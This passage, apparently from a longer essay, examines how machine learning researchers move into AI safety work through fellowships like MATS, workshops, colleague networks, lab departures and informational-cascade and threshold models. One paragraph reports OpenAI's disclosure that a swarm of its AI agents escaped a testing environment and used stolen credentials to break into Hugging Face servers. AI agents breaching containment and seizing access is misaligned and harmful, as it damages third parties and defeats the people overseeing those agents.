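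The 2025 survey is weaker evidence on careers than the earlier one, because MATS gives no response rate, warns that the respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni, and recommends treating the results as an upper bound. The employment figures also don't match. The text gives the share working at AI safety organisations as 50% to 80% or more, depending on the cohort, but every cohort in the table is at 83% or above.

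The answers about what MATS had caused would be unreliable even with a higher response rate. In 2024, 78% of respondents said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" could mean a chance of 10% or 60%. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post. To answer well, alumni would have to know what they would have done instead, including which other fellowship might have taken them. They may also feel grateful to a programme that paid and housed them, and some still depend on it for contacts.

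A few people are better placed to judge, such as founders, who presumably know how their organisations came about. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, has said that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without MATS. But MATS uses the remark in its advertising, and it would not have chosen a remark from an alumnus who said the programme made no difference.

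### Too few people to supervise the newcomers

Hobbhahn also mentors for MATS, and the field badly needs more mentors. Teichman's interviewees described a surplus of talented junior researchers and a shortage of senior ones to supervise them. An organisation with money to hire may still turn people away, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. It therefore looks for people who need hardly any supervision, most of whom have already been supervised elsewhere.

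The shortage gives employers another reason to prefer people whom they or their colleagues already know. The same problem starts earlier, when people apply for fellowships. MATS found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation improved an applicant's chances more than any other type of reference. But having such a reference was only modestly related to how highly mentors later rated the fellow, and most of that relationship disappeared once MATS accounted for the rest of the application. So a contact in the field seems to help people get into MATS more than it predicts how well they will do there.

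University groups run short of mentors too. The Harvard and MIT organisers were already asking for volunteers in 2022 because they expected many more capable students than supervisors. At Georgia Tech, people who finish the introductory course usually aren't ready for a fellowship like MATS, and few professors there work on safety. The organisers supervised six projects themselves and expect two to produce something publishable. But participants and organisers mostly blamed a lack of time when projects failed. When the organisers instead offered to help course graduates approach outside mentors with their own ideas, nobody followed through, so more mentors would not have helped those people much.

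In the 2024 survey, the MATS mentors who provided less value generally had very little time or less mentoring experience. A programme that responds to the mentor shortage by giving busy researchers more fellows could easily make this problem worse. MATS has expanded to three cohorts a year and scheduled its first autumn programme to finish on 4 December 2026.

Some of Teichman's interviewees thought that three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. They also expected AI to reduce demand for junior people who mainly run experiments, within two to five years, and to increase demand for good judgement about what to work on. If they are right, newcomers will have more need of that judgement, which is hard to develop without a mentor. Twenty-three interviews can't establish how common these views are, and MATS has an interest in hearing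 that mentored fellowships are important. But the complaint about mentors matches what student organisers have said independently since 2022.

### Researchers who already have an agenda

An experienced machine learning researcher who moves into safety could become a mentor fairly quickly, so one such switch may be worth several new students to the field. But the programmes that serve students well are a poor fit for people like this. A professor with a lab and grants is unlikely to spend a summer as somebody's fellow. People with doctoral-level education did make up a rising share of MATS applicants over four cohorts, from 20% to 28%, according to MATS, but a recent PhD in any subject would count towards that. (The figure for the summer 2026 cohort is only 8%, but the shares listed for that cohort add up to 75%, so some of the data must be missing.)

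Workshops require a much smaller commitment. In February 2023, researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University organised a two-day meeting on alignment for 80 people. *Alignment Workshop talks* describes the attendees as among the world's leading machine learning researchers. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation in Berkeley, has since run a series of Alignment Workshops. It recorded 149 participants at the *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* in New Orleans and over 300 at the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*. More than 200 people came to the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* in March, and nearly 200 to the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* in July.

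FAR.AI held the New Orleans and San Diego workshops just before NeurIPS, and the Seoul workshop alongside ICML. Many machine learning researchers travel to these conferences anyway, so they can look into safety by adding a day or two to the trip, without telling their department that they are thinking of changing fields. FAR.AI said in *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) that it wanted the New Orleans workshop to inform attendees about recent work, help them explore new research directions and let them find collaborators with similar interests.

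The talks are mostly technical, and often give researchers a problem they could work on with skills they already have. In Seoul, Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI explained how automating AI research might make capabilities advance faster than safety work, then asked the researchers to build ways to measure whether this was happening. Hobbhahn had more success suggesting this kind of problem to academics, because it was close to their existing work.

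Talking to strangers is also easier at a workshop that has selected its guests. A newcomer to the London meeting wrote in *My First AI Safety Workshop* that people at every level of seniority were willing to talk, and thought this was partly because everyone there had met a certain standard. The newcomer had far more conversations than planned. An established researcher might get the same welcome, and would also see respected peers treating the subject as normal science.

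FAR.AI has published no figures on how many attendees later changed their research. Its *Events* page has testimonials instead. Brad Knox, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, calls the workshop "the most productive academic event per unit of time" Knox has attended. Anca Dragan, who directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, says it is becoming her favourite event in the field. Dragan already worked on safety, as did many of the speakers in San Diego, including Bengio and Bowman. FAR.AI doesn't say how many of the 300 attendees did. If most of them did, the workshops may be very good at helping safety researchers find one another while bringing few new people into the field.

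The student groups have had some small but more specific results with professors. In 2025–26 the Georgia Tech organisers held one-to-one meetings with about eight professors they hadn't worked with before. These led to several new projects, including one on interpreting AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. At least six faculty members also promised verbally to contribute to a planned safety research centre. One MATS alumnus said they had got more people at their university interested in alignment and that their advisor was going to teach a course on safety. Professors can do any of these things without giving up their existing research agendas, so they don't amount to a move into AI safety.

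## Colleagues, referrals and the standing of safety work in AI labs

Someone at a large AI company may only need to ask for a transfer to try safety research, because the company already has a safety team, while a professor may need a workshop, a sabbatical and a new grant. Colleagues can influence such a transfer without trying to persuade anyone.

Colleagues can show researchers what safety work is like. A machine learning researcher who sits near a safety team will see people running experiments, reading what models wrote and fixing broken code, which is much like the researcher's own job. This is harder to see from a distance, where safety research can look like philosophy about disasters that haven't happened. Some researchers will find the similarity to their own job reassuring, and others will decide that safety work looks dull.

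At Anthropic, even staff with no interest in safety research now face an everyday version of scalable oversight, one of the field's central problems. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff build tools to keep track of the agents instead. It would be interesting to know whether people who spend their days overseeing agents become more likely to join the safety team.

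Colleagues also hear about openings and can vouch for people. Anthropic's hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise in a particular area. Those qualities are hard to see on a CV, so a recommendation from someone who has watched the applicant work may now count for more. The change could also help researchers from other fields, who lack the expertise but may have good judgement.

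People also learn from colleagues which work earns respect. If a good engineer joins the safety team, others will notice whether everyone congratulates them or asks what went wrong.

### Acquaintances and job openings

The best evidence on how contacts lead to jobs comes from outside AI safety. In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that acquaintances, or "weak ties", are especially useful for finding work, because close friends mostly know the same things you do. Later studies of large social networks seemed to contradict this, since people more often ended up working where their close friends worked. But homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends, could explain this pattern. Two roboticists with forty friends in common could easily end up at the same company without either helping the other.

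LinkedIn got round this problem by experiment. Its People You May Know feature suggests new connections, and in 2015 and 2019 the company randomly assigned users to different versions of it. Some versions increased the number of distant connections people made, and others increased the number of close ones. The experiments covered more than 20 million people, who made about 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 jobs. Researchers from LinkedIn and several American universities used the random assignment to work out what effects the connections had.

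They measured the closeness of two people partly by the contacts they shared. If person *i* has D*i* connections, person *j* has D*j*, and they have M in common, the strength of their tie is

M / (D*i* + D*j* − M − 2)

The strength of a connection between two people is the number of people they both know, divided by the number that at least one of them knows, not counting the two themselves. Suppose Anil, from the speech recognition lab, has 200 connections. He connects with a labmate who has 150, and they share 60, so the strength of their connection is 60/288, or about 0.21. He also connects with an evaluations researcher from a conference, who has 300 connections and shares only 4 with him. The strength of that connection is 4/494, or about 0.008.

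The researchers counted a tie as leading to a job if one person joined the other's employer at least a year after the other started there and at least a year after the two connected. In the raw data, stronger ties were associated with more such moves, as in the earlier studies. But when the researchers used only the differences created by random assignment, the chance of a job rose with the number of mutual contacts up to about ten and then fell. When they measured closeness by how often two people messaged each other, the weakest ties helped most. The chance that any single new tie led to a job was small, well under 1%.

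In the 2019 experiments, weak ties also led to more job applications than strong ties in industries suited to machine learning, but the experiments were too recent to show who was eventually hired.

This is fairly encouraging for people outside AI safety, who are much more likely to have met a safety researcher once at a conference than to live with one. But the LinkedIn data don't show what the contact did. The contact may have mentioned a vacancy, written a reference, or only made the company seem like a place where people like Anil work. Most people who changed jobs also presumably stayed in the same line of work.

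The experiments also seem to conflict with interviews by John Teichman of MATS, in which hiring managers preferred close contacts. Both findings may be right if distant contacts matter more for hearing about a job and close ones for getting it. The evaluations researcher can tell Anil that a team is hiring, but can't tell the team how Anil copes when an experiment keeps failing. The LinkedIn results don't separate these two kinds of help, so they can't be used to test this explanation.

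### From robotics to safety at Google DeepMind

In 2024 Alex Irpan moved within Google DeepMind from robotics to the AI safety team. His blog post explaining why is an unusually detailed account of an established machine learning researcher making the switch.

The first reasons he gave were unrelated to safety. After eight years he had been on the robotics team longer than any of his last three managers, and he wanted a change. He had considered one three years earlier, but then his puzzle team won the MIT Mystery Hunt, a competition whose winners have to write the next one. Writing it took all of 2022, and recovering took much of 2023. The timing of his switch therefore partly reflects the hunt, though it might otherwise be attributed to ChatGPT or a colleague's example.

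His interests had also drifted away from robotics. He had always cared more about how agents learn to act than about the robots themselves, and his favourite method was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. But robotics had largely turned to imitation learning, in which the system copies demonstrations. Software agents built on language models also looked likely to become useful before general-purpose robots. These reasons better explain why he left robotics than why he chose safety, since he could have joined a team that makes software agents more capable.

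Irpan's case for safety started from problems that most machine learning researchers have met. A system often optimises something slightly different from what its designers want, and it can fail in situations they forgot to test. People currently deal with these problems by paying close attention, but Irpan doubted that this would be enough for systems that outperform humans or produce millions of outputs a second.

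Irpan also estimated the chance that AI would "wreck everything" by working through a list of questions: how likely transformative AI is by a certain date, how likely it then is to develop goals, how likely a system with goals is to seek power, and how likely a power-seeking system is to succeed. Multiplying his answers gave about a 2% chance of catastrophe. He didn't publish the separate answers, but 80%, 50%, 25% and 20% would produce that result. Doubling only the last two would raise it to 8%, so the exact figure isn't very reliable. Irpan thought a 2% risk was worth attention, but plenty of people could accept the same number and stay in robotics. He said he wasn't calculating expected utility and simply found the problem interesting.

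Safety research had also changed. In the early 2010s much of it was mathematical theory about idealised agents. Irpan enjoyed the theory but doubted that any of it would matter. By 2024 there was a lot of experimental work, which suited his skills better.

Of these reasons, boredom after eight years was hardly social, but the arguments mostly reached him through other people. During what he called his effective altruism phase, from about 2015 to 2018, he made connections through which he still occasionally went to Bay Area events, and people sent him posts from LessWrong, where he had no account. By 2024 he felt little affinity for the movement and little hostility towards it, though he seems to have taken ideas from it.

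Irpan doesn't seem to have deferred much to the people around him. He expected powerful AI sooner than the general public did but later than people working directly on the leading language models. Some people had told him that a 10% chance of it within five years was crazily high, and others that it was crazily low. Someone he discussed careers with argued for staying in robotics, because research rewards specialists and robotics experience is scarce. Irpan admitted that this counted against leaving, but answered that other areas of AI would soon face the same kinds of difficulty as robotics, so some of his experience would carry over.

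The growth of experimental safety work may have been the biggest social influence on him, though it didn't depend on anyone persuading him. Other researchers had built a field in which a roboticist could be useful, and his employer had a team he could join. He might well have moved without his effective altruist contacts, because by 2024 the arguments were easy to find elsewhere, but without the experimental work he would probably have gone to work on software agents. The post doesn't mention whether he had friends on the safety team or whether anybody there encouraged him. He warned that the move might not be permanent.

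### Leaving together

Irpan changed his field and kept his employer. In the best-known group moves between AI labs, most people did the opposite.

Anthropic began in 2021 with seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with a technology as powerful as AI. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

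At first, Anthropic seems to have gathered existing safety researchers more than it drew new people into the field. Two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, and according to Nolan, most of its early employees also came from the AI safety community. In a data set of career moves, however, this would look like a dramatic case of contagion, because seven connected people went to a safety-focused lab at about the same time.

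Colleagues probably affected the decision to leave. An employee who is unhappy with the management and finds that six capable colleagues feel the same way can start a rival company with them, rather than just complain or resign. Still, all seven had worked under the same leaders, so a shared grievance could explain much of the move even if nobody persuaded anyone else.

Safety researchers' departures from OpenAI in 2024 were similar. In May, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control superhuman AI, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Later that month he joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research. His move was a serious loss for OpenAI, but it didn't add anyone to the field.

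John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, is harder to classify. He also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, but was better known for reinforcement learning and for helping to create ChatGPT. In August 2024 he moved to Anthropic, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment. About six months later he left for Thinking Machines, a general AI start-up, so it is doubtful that the move to Anthropic lasted long enough to count as a change of field.

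A lab founded by safety researchers can later attract people from other fields, who may not work on safety after they join. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and many of them sell its products, write its contracts or make its models more capable. A language-model researcher who leaves Google to make Anthropic's models faster has changed employers but has not moved into safety work.

### What standing looks like, and the old taboo

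Researchers often say that safety work has gained or lost status, but this claim is hard to check unless status means something observable. In an AI lab, it could mean how much attention leaders give the work, how much computing power it gets, how often the people doing it are promoted, whether they can publish, and whether good researchers elsewhere in the company want to join them.

Attention from leaders is the most visible sign of a safety team's standing, but also the easiest to give. Computing power is stronger evidence, because a safety team can only have it if someone else goes without. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the team that Sutskever and Leike led. Leike's complaint less than a year later suggests that the promise had overstated the team's standing. Comparing promotion rates for safety researchers and equally experienced capabilities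 researchers would also be useful, but companies don't normally release those figures.

Publication is an ambiguous sign of how much a company values safety work. A company may let its safety team publish freely because the papers would give competitors little advantage. Publishing helps the researchers' reputations outside the company, but managers may consider the work less valuable than the research they keep secret. Transfers into safety teams are probably a better sign of what peers think. When one of the most senior people on a robotics team chooses safety, as Irpan did, colleagues learn that someone with other options wanted to do it.

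All of this can affect a researcher whose views on AI risk haven't changed. Someone who was already worried may learn that acting on the worry won't ruin their career. Others may move into safety for the prestige, and may leave if other work becomes more prestigious.

Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that a taboo on talking about human extinction had set back public discussion by years, but that he had seen more researchers become concerned over time. Hundreds of AI researchers signed his 2023 statement on extinction risk. By November 2026, Anthropic's share prospectus was warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't prove how worried anyone is, but it does show that lawyers now approve language that researchers once feared would damage their careers.

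Private opinion may have changed less than what people say. While the subject was taboo, researchers who shared Krueger's concern had good reason to keep quiet, and each may have thought that almost nobody agreed. Some who seem to have changed their minds since may only have stopped hiding their views. Krueger's is also only one person's account, and he was urging politicians to act at the time, though others remember the subject as similarly disreputable.

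Concern about AI can become respectable without raising the standing of safety research. Krueger told the same committee that interpretability, testing and alignment are technically inadequate, and that the world should stop the development of superintelligent AI. A researcher who found him convincing might go into campaigning or policy instead of joining a lab's safety team.

### Why colleagues at one lab agree

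*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported that 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded to a survey expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The question was about capability, not danger, so staff who expected such an AI may have had no misgivings about it. But Bengio turned to safety only after he came to expect human-level AI fairly soon, and people who already expect this don't need to be persuaded of it first.

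Anthropic may hire people who already hold this view, or employees may come to hold it because their colleagues do. The company's rapid growth favours the first explanation. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median employee had been there for only about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If this rough outside estimate is close, many of the respondents had had little time to absorb their colleagues' views. People who expect little from AI are also unlikely to apply.

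Nine months may be long enough, though. Dario Amodei leads the staff by writing essays and long memos and by giving talks to the whole company twice a month, which employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), which relays a Washington Post article. In nine months, an employee could have heard roughly eighteen of these talks.

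A third possibility is that the staff agree because they all use very capable AI every day. The survey team leans towards this explanation, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a detailed summary on a Korean forum for machine learning developers. Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in both groups, so the team thought they had similar theories of the labour market but different experience of AI. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults.

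However, daily use doesn't fully explain the difference between the two groups. They disagreed about the future but largely agreed about what AI could already do, where daily use should have given staff the clearest advantage. Perhaps staff had seen the models improve quickly and expected this to continue, but they had also chosen to work at a company that expects the same.

The 1,334 respondents behind the 91% came from every department at Anthropic, which probably had at least twice that many employees in August, so the figure should not be read as the opinion of its safety researchers or of the whole company. The answers were also unweighted, and staff could skip a question but not answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% of the US adults chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the survey team left them out of the percentages. These differences are unlikely to explain the gap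 of 52 percentage points between staff and US adults. When the polling company repeated the survey with US adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%, so opinion was also changing among people who had never heard one of Amodei's talks.

Anthropic could learn a lot about hiring and influence by asking recruits the same question before their first day and again a year later. If about 91% already said yes before they started, colleagues can't have done much to cause the agreement. If the figure began at 60% and rose, colleagues' influence or daily use of AI would be the better explanation. Comparing recruits with equally heavy AI users at other companies would help separate the two.

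### The dismissals at OpenAI

Safety researchers can also lose standing, or seem to their colleagues to have lost it. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over an alleged leak of confidential information to an outside safety organisation.

In July, OpenAI had disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said OpenAI had given him no further details.

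ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the other disputed facts. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not publicly identify the information.

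Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have published, because the researchers were describing their own conduct and OpenAI was defending its decision. A company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who shares secrets, even with a safety organisation, but it can also use a confidentiality rule to get rid of an employee it finds troublesome.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three dismissed researchers wrote that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" as they used to. The three had already left the company, so they were probably relying on what friends inside told them. Most employees can't see the investigation, so an engineer thinking of joining a safety team might reasonably conclude that dealing with outside evaluators is a risky part of the job,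 even if the three did break the rules.

On the other hand, OpenAI had paid people to talk to an independent evaluator about its own failure, a job that hardly any company would have thought of creating when Krueger was a student. Safety work can be dangerous to the people who do it even when it has an official place in a company.

### Whether a safety lab is safe

People disagree about whether working at Anthropic deserves respect at all. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accused it of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN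 #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

The number doesn't measure what safety researchers think of Anthropic. The signatories include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants the world to stop building superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for arguing that AI should advance faster. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the mathematician Peter Scholze also signed. The Center for AI Safety said in its newsletter that it led the effort, but in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it said it had "joined" a coalition.

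Some criticism comes from people who have worked on safety inside the labs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had made news in September, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day of the share sale. Former employees also told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

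Anthropic replies that it wants to start a "race to the top" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed, so that its rivals have to compete on safety too. It could be doing this while also speeding up the race, and researchers who agree about the size of the risk can reasonably disagree about which effect is larger. Someone who takes a job there may now gain the respect of new colleagues but face disapproval from old friends in the field.

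The signatories also claimed that Anthropic uses its safety branding to attract employees. If they are right, its reputation has been drawing in people who already cared about safety, and losing that reputation should change who applies. Anthropic could check by comparing how many experienced safety researchers apply or turn down offers after November 2026 with how many did in the year before.

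## When researchers follow the judgement of others

Before moving into AI safety, a researcher would ideally know how capable AI will become and how soon, whether anyone will be able to control it, which research might help, and whether they would be good at the work. Almost everyone who considers the move, whether or not they make it, relies on other people's judgement for some of this.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argues in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* that it isn't hard to find people who are smarter than you and have thought about a problem for longer, so adopting their view, or an average of their views, will often serve you better than trying to form your own. Nanda does this for biosecurity. The argument is strongest when the people you trust have studied the problem independently of one another.

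### Ten colleagues and one podcast

Suppose a researcher has no opinion on whether AI will soon be able to do most AI research by itself, and so starts at even odds. Ten colleagues then say that it will. If each colleague worked the question out separately, by a method that gives the right answer 70% of the time, each one's agreement multiplies the odds by 7/3, and all ten together bring them to about 4,800 to 1. But if all ten heard the claim from the same podcast guest, who is right 70% of the time, the odds are only 7 to 3, even though the researcher hears the claim ten times in both cases.

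Most real groups are somewhere in between. A colleague's agreement adds some evidence if they went through the guest's argument and would have objected to a flaw in it, but it adds none if they only repeat the conclusion.

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) guessed that few people who quoted a timeline, or forecast of when very capable AI will arrive, had worked one out themselves. Clarke also suspected that people treated each other's timelines as independent when they might all come from the same ten or so people. If so, the community would be too sure of its forecasts, and groups of friends could settle on a date without good reason.

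A reader of Clarke's post reported that in 2018 more than a dozen people told them AI was about to reach a certain milestone (the reader no longer remembered which). Asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. The reader spoke to a couple of those smart people, who had also heard it from smart people, and the claim turned out to come from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI reached the milestone about a year later. The dozen had done well to listen to Hassabis, but their agreement was worth only about as much as his forecast alone.

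Clarke also surveyed users of the effective altruism forum and LessWrong, asking whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on timelines. The 91 respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views depended on similar assumptions, and some of the less popular names probably deferred to the popular ones, so there were fewer independent sources than names. Many respondents did say they relied on their own judgement, but that may be partly because forum users admire people who do. Anyone could answer the survey, which is four years old and doesn't show how many respondents did machine learning research.

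Another reader of Clarke's post warned that people often fool themselves about whether they are deferring. When someone they respect gives technical reasons for expecting AI soon, they think they are weighing the reasons, but they are really using them as an excuse to trust the person.

### A cascade in a speech lab

People can end up ignoring their own evidence even when they are sensible, honest and under no pressure to conform. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how this happens in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their model, people choose one after another and see what earlier people chose but not why. A person is in an informational cascade when their best choice is the same whatever their own evidence suggests.

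Suppose Ruth and Anil's speech recognition lab has a third member, Petra, and that switching to safety is either right for all three or wrong for all three, with even odds at the start. Each has done some private reading and formed an impression, for or against, that is right 70% of the time.

1. Ruth decides first. Her impression is favourable, which makes the odds 7 to 3, so she switches.
2. Anil sees this and works out what Ruth's impression must have been. If his own were unfavourable, the two would cancel out, and he would go with his own and stay. In fact his is favourable too, and he switches.
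3. Petra can infer two favourable impressions. The odds are now (7/3)², or 49 to 9, which is about 5.4 to 1 in favour. Her own impression is unfavourable. Taking it into account brings the odds back down to 7 to 3, which still favours switching, so she switches.

Petra would have switched whatever she had read, so the fourth person learns nothing from her choice. The fourth person is in the same position as Petra, and so is everyone after that. Even after a hundred people have switched, the next person has only Ruth's and Anil's impressions to go on, plus their own.

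If switching is a mistake, there is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that Ruth and Anil both get the wrong impression and everyone after them makes the same mistake. A cascade can also start later, because if the first two people disagree, their choices cancel out and the next two start afresh. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) takes this into account and gives the chance that the eventual cascade is correct as p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the chance that each impression is right. When p is 0.7, this is about 84%.

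Following others has therefore helped Petra somewhat, since her own impression would have been right only 70% of the time. But accuracy stops improving at 84%, however many people join. If eleven people had told each other their impressions and gone with the majority, they would have been right 92% of the time, and a larger group would have done even better. The others never learn about Petra's doubts, which would have been useful to them.

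### What breaks a cascade

A little new evidence can end a cascade because the cascade rests on so little. Suppose fifty people have switched, and then somebody publishes a finding against switching that is as reliable as one person's private impression. The finding lowers the odds in favour of switching from 49:9 to 7:3. The next person with an unfavourable impression now faces even odds and follows that impression, so choices again reveal what people privately think. The finding would have had the same effect after five hundred switches.

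Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of occasional public evidence in a version of their model where impressions are right 75% of the time. Without public evidence, the thousandth person has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. The chance rises to 86% with an average of one public release of evidence per thousand people, and to 98% with ten. But poor evidence released before anyone has chosen can make the first choices less informative and leave some later people worse off.

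The model relies on several assumptions that fit AI safety poorly. Researchers don't choose one at a time in a known order. Switching isn't equally good for everyone, because some people's skills may suit the work better than others'. Researchers also have more than two options. Nicholas Carlini, for example, moved about half his working time to newer risks, which reveals more about how he weighed the evidence than a yes-or-no choice would. The 2021 paper shows that cascades may not form when people can choose from a fine enough range of actions.

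The biggest difference from a typical information cascade is that safety researchers publish their reasons at length. Anyone can read Bengio's essay on why he moved into safety, and anyone could try ChatGPT themselves. That makes a cascade covering the whole field unlikely. A cascade on a narrower question is more plausible, especially on AI timelines, because people pass on a date without the reasoning.

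Safety researchers also disagree more than they would in a simple cascade. In 17 interviews with AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected. The field seemed more divided on important questions than outsiders might think. Still, people who disagree about strategy may all have accepted on trust that the problem deserves a career.

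Laboratory experiments suggest that people are less willing to follow others than the model predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 such experiments and found that the average player went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although any odds better than even would have justified doing so. Petra faced odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1, so the average player in her place would only just have followed.

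That player would have stayed in speech recognition under the slightly different rules of the 1992 version, in which an undecided person tosses a coin. Anil's switch is then weaker evidence, because he might have had an unfavourable impression and switched after getting heads. The odds against Petra's own impression come to only about 1.3 to 1. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) dispute Weizsäcker's estimates in a published comment, so the 2-to-1 figure may not hold up. If people really are this stubborn, they lose money but help those who come after them, because their choices still reveal something about their own impressions. Players in a laboratory are also following strangers, whereas a doctoral student may find it harder to discount an admired mentor.

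### Ten thresholds

A researcher can follow others into AI safety without learning anything from them. Someone already sure that AI is dangerous may still not want to be the only person in their department working on safety, with no co-authors and a head of department who considers the danger science fiction. Each colleague who moves into the field makes this less of a problem.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes situations like this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. At that number, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. The paper's main example is a riot, in which each rioter is less likely to be arrested as the crowd grows.

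Suppose a department has ten researchers with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The researcher with a threshold of 0 switches to safety even though no one else has. The one with a threshold of 1 then switches, and with two researchers now in safety, so does the one with a threshold of 2. This continues until all ten have switched.

If the researcher whose threshold was 1 has just had a child and now wants two colleagues to go first, the first researcher still switches, but nobody follows. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

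A visitor would probably conclude that the first department was full of people worried about AI and that the second had one eccentric. Granovetter warned against this inference with the example of newspapers describing one crowd as radicals and an almost identical one as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Macy and Evtushenko, who later revisited the model, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from a group's average interest to how that interest is distributed within it. An accurate survey of average concern among machine learning researchers could therefore be a poor guide to how many will switch.

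The example also shows why it is difficult to give one person credit for a switch. If the researcher with a threshold of 1 had taken a job elsewhere, eight others would have stayed where they were, including some who might never have spoken to that colleague.

A movement into safety could reverse more easily if it is a cascade than if it depends on researchers' thresholds. New evidence can quickly undo a cascade, however many people have joined. But if researchers waited for company, jobs and respectability, each arrival makes the move more comfortable for the rest, and a good argument that the risk is small might not send many of them back. The field probably has some of both. Its growing number of jobs and fellowships gives people reasons to stay that don't depend on the latest evidence about AI.

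### One friend may not be enough

Granovetter's thresholds count everyone in the group, but most people pay more attention to those they know. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) distinguish between things that can spread through contact with one person, such as a cold or a football score, and complex contagions, which people adopt only after contact with at least two others who already have. They expect complex contagions when a choice is costly, risky or controversial, and leaving an established research topic can be all three.

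The number of people matters, not the number of conversations. Krueger sent 21 messages in the Montreal email thread, but to a labmate with a threshold of two he was still one worried colleague. A second person in the lab who agreed with him might have influenced that labmate more than another 21 messages.

Centola and Macy give four reasons why several contacts can influence someone when one does not. Some activities, such as reading groups, become more worthwhile as more people take part. A surprising claim is more credible when it comes from several people. An unusual choice looks more legitimate when several friends have made it, so others are less likely to treat it as odd. Emotions also build up when people gather, as may happen at a weekend retreat.

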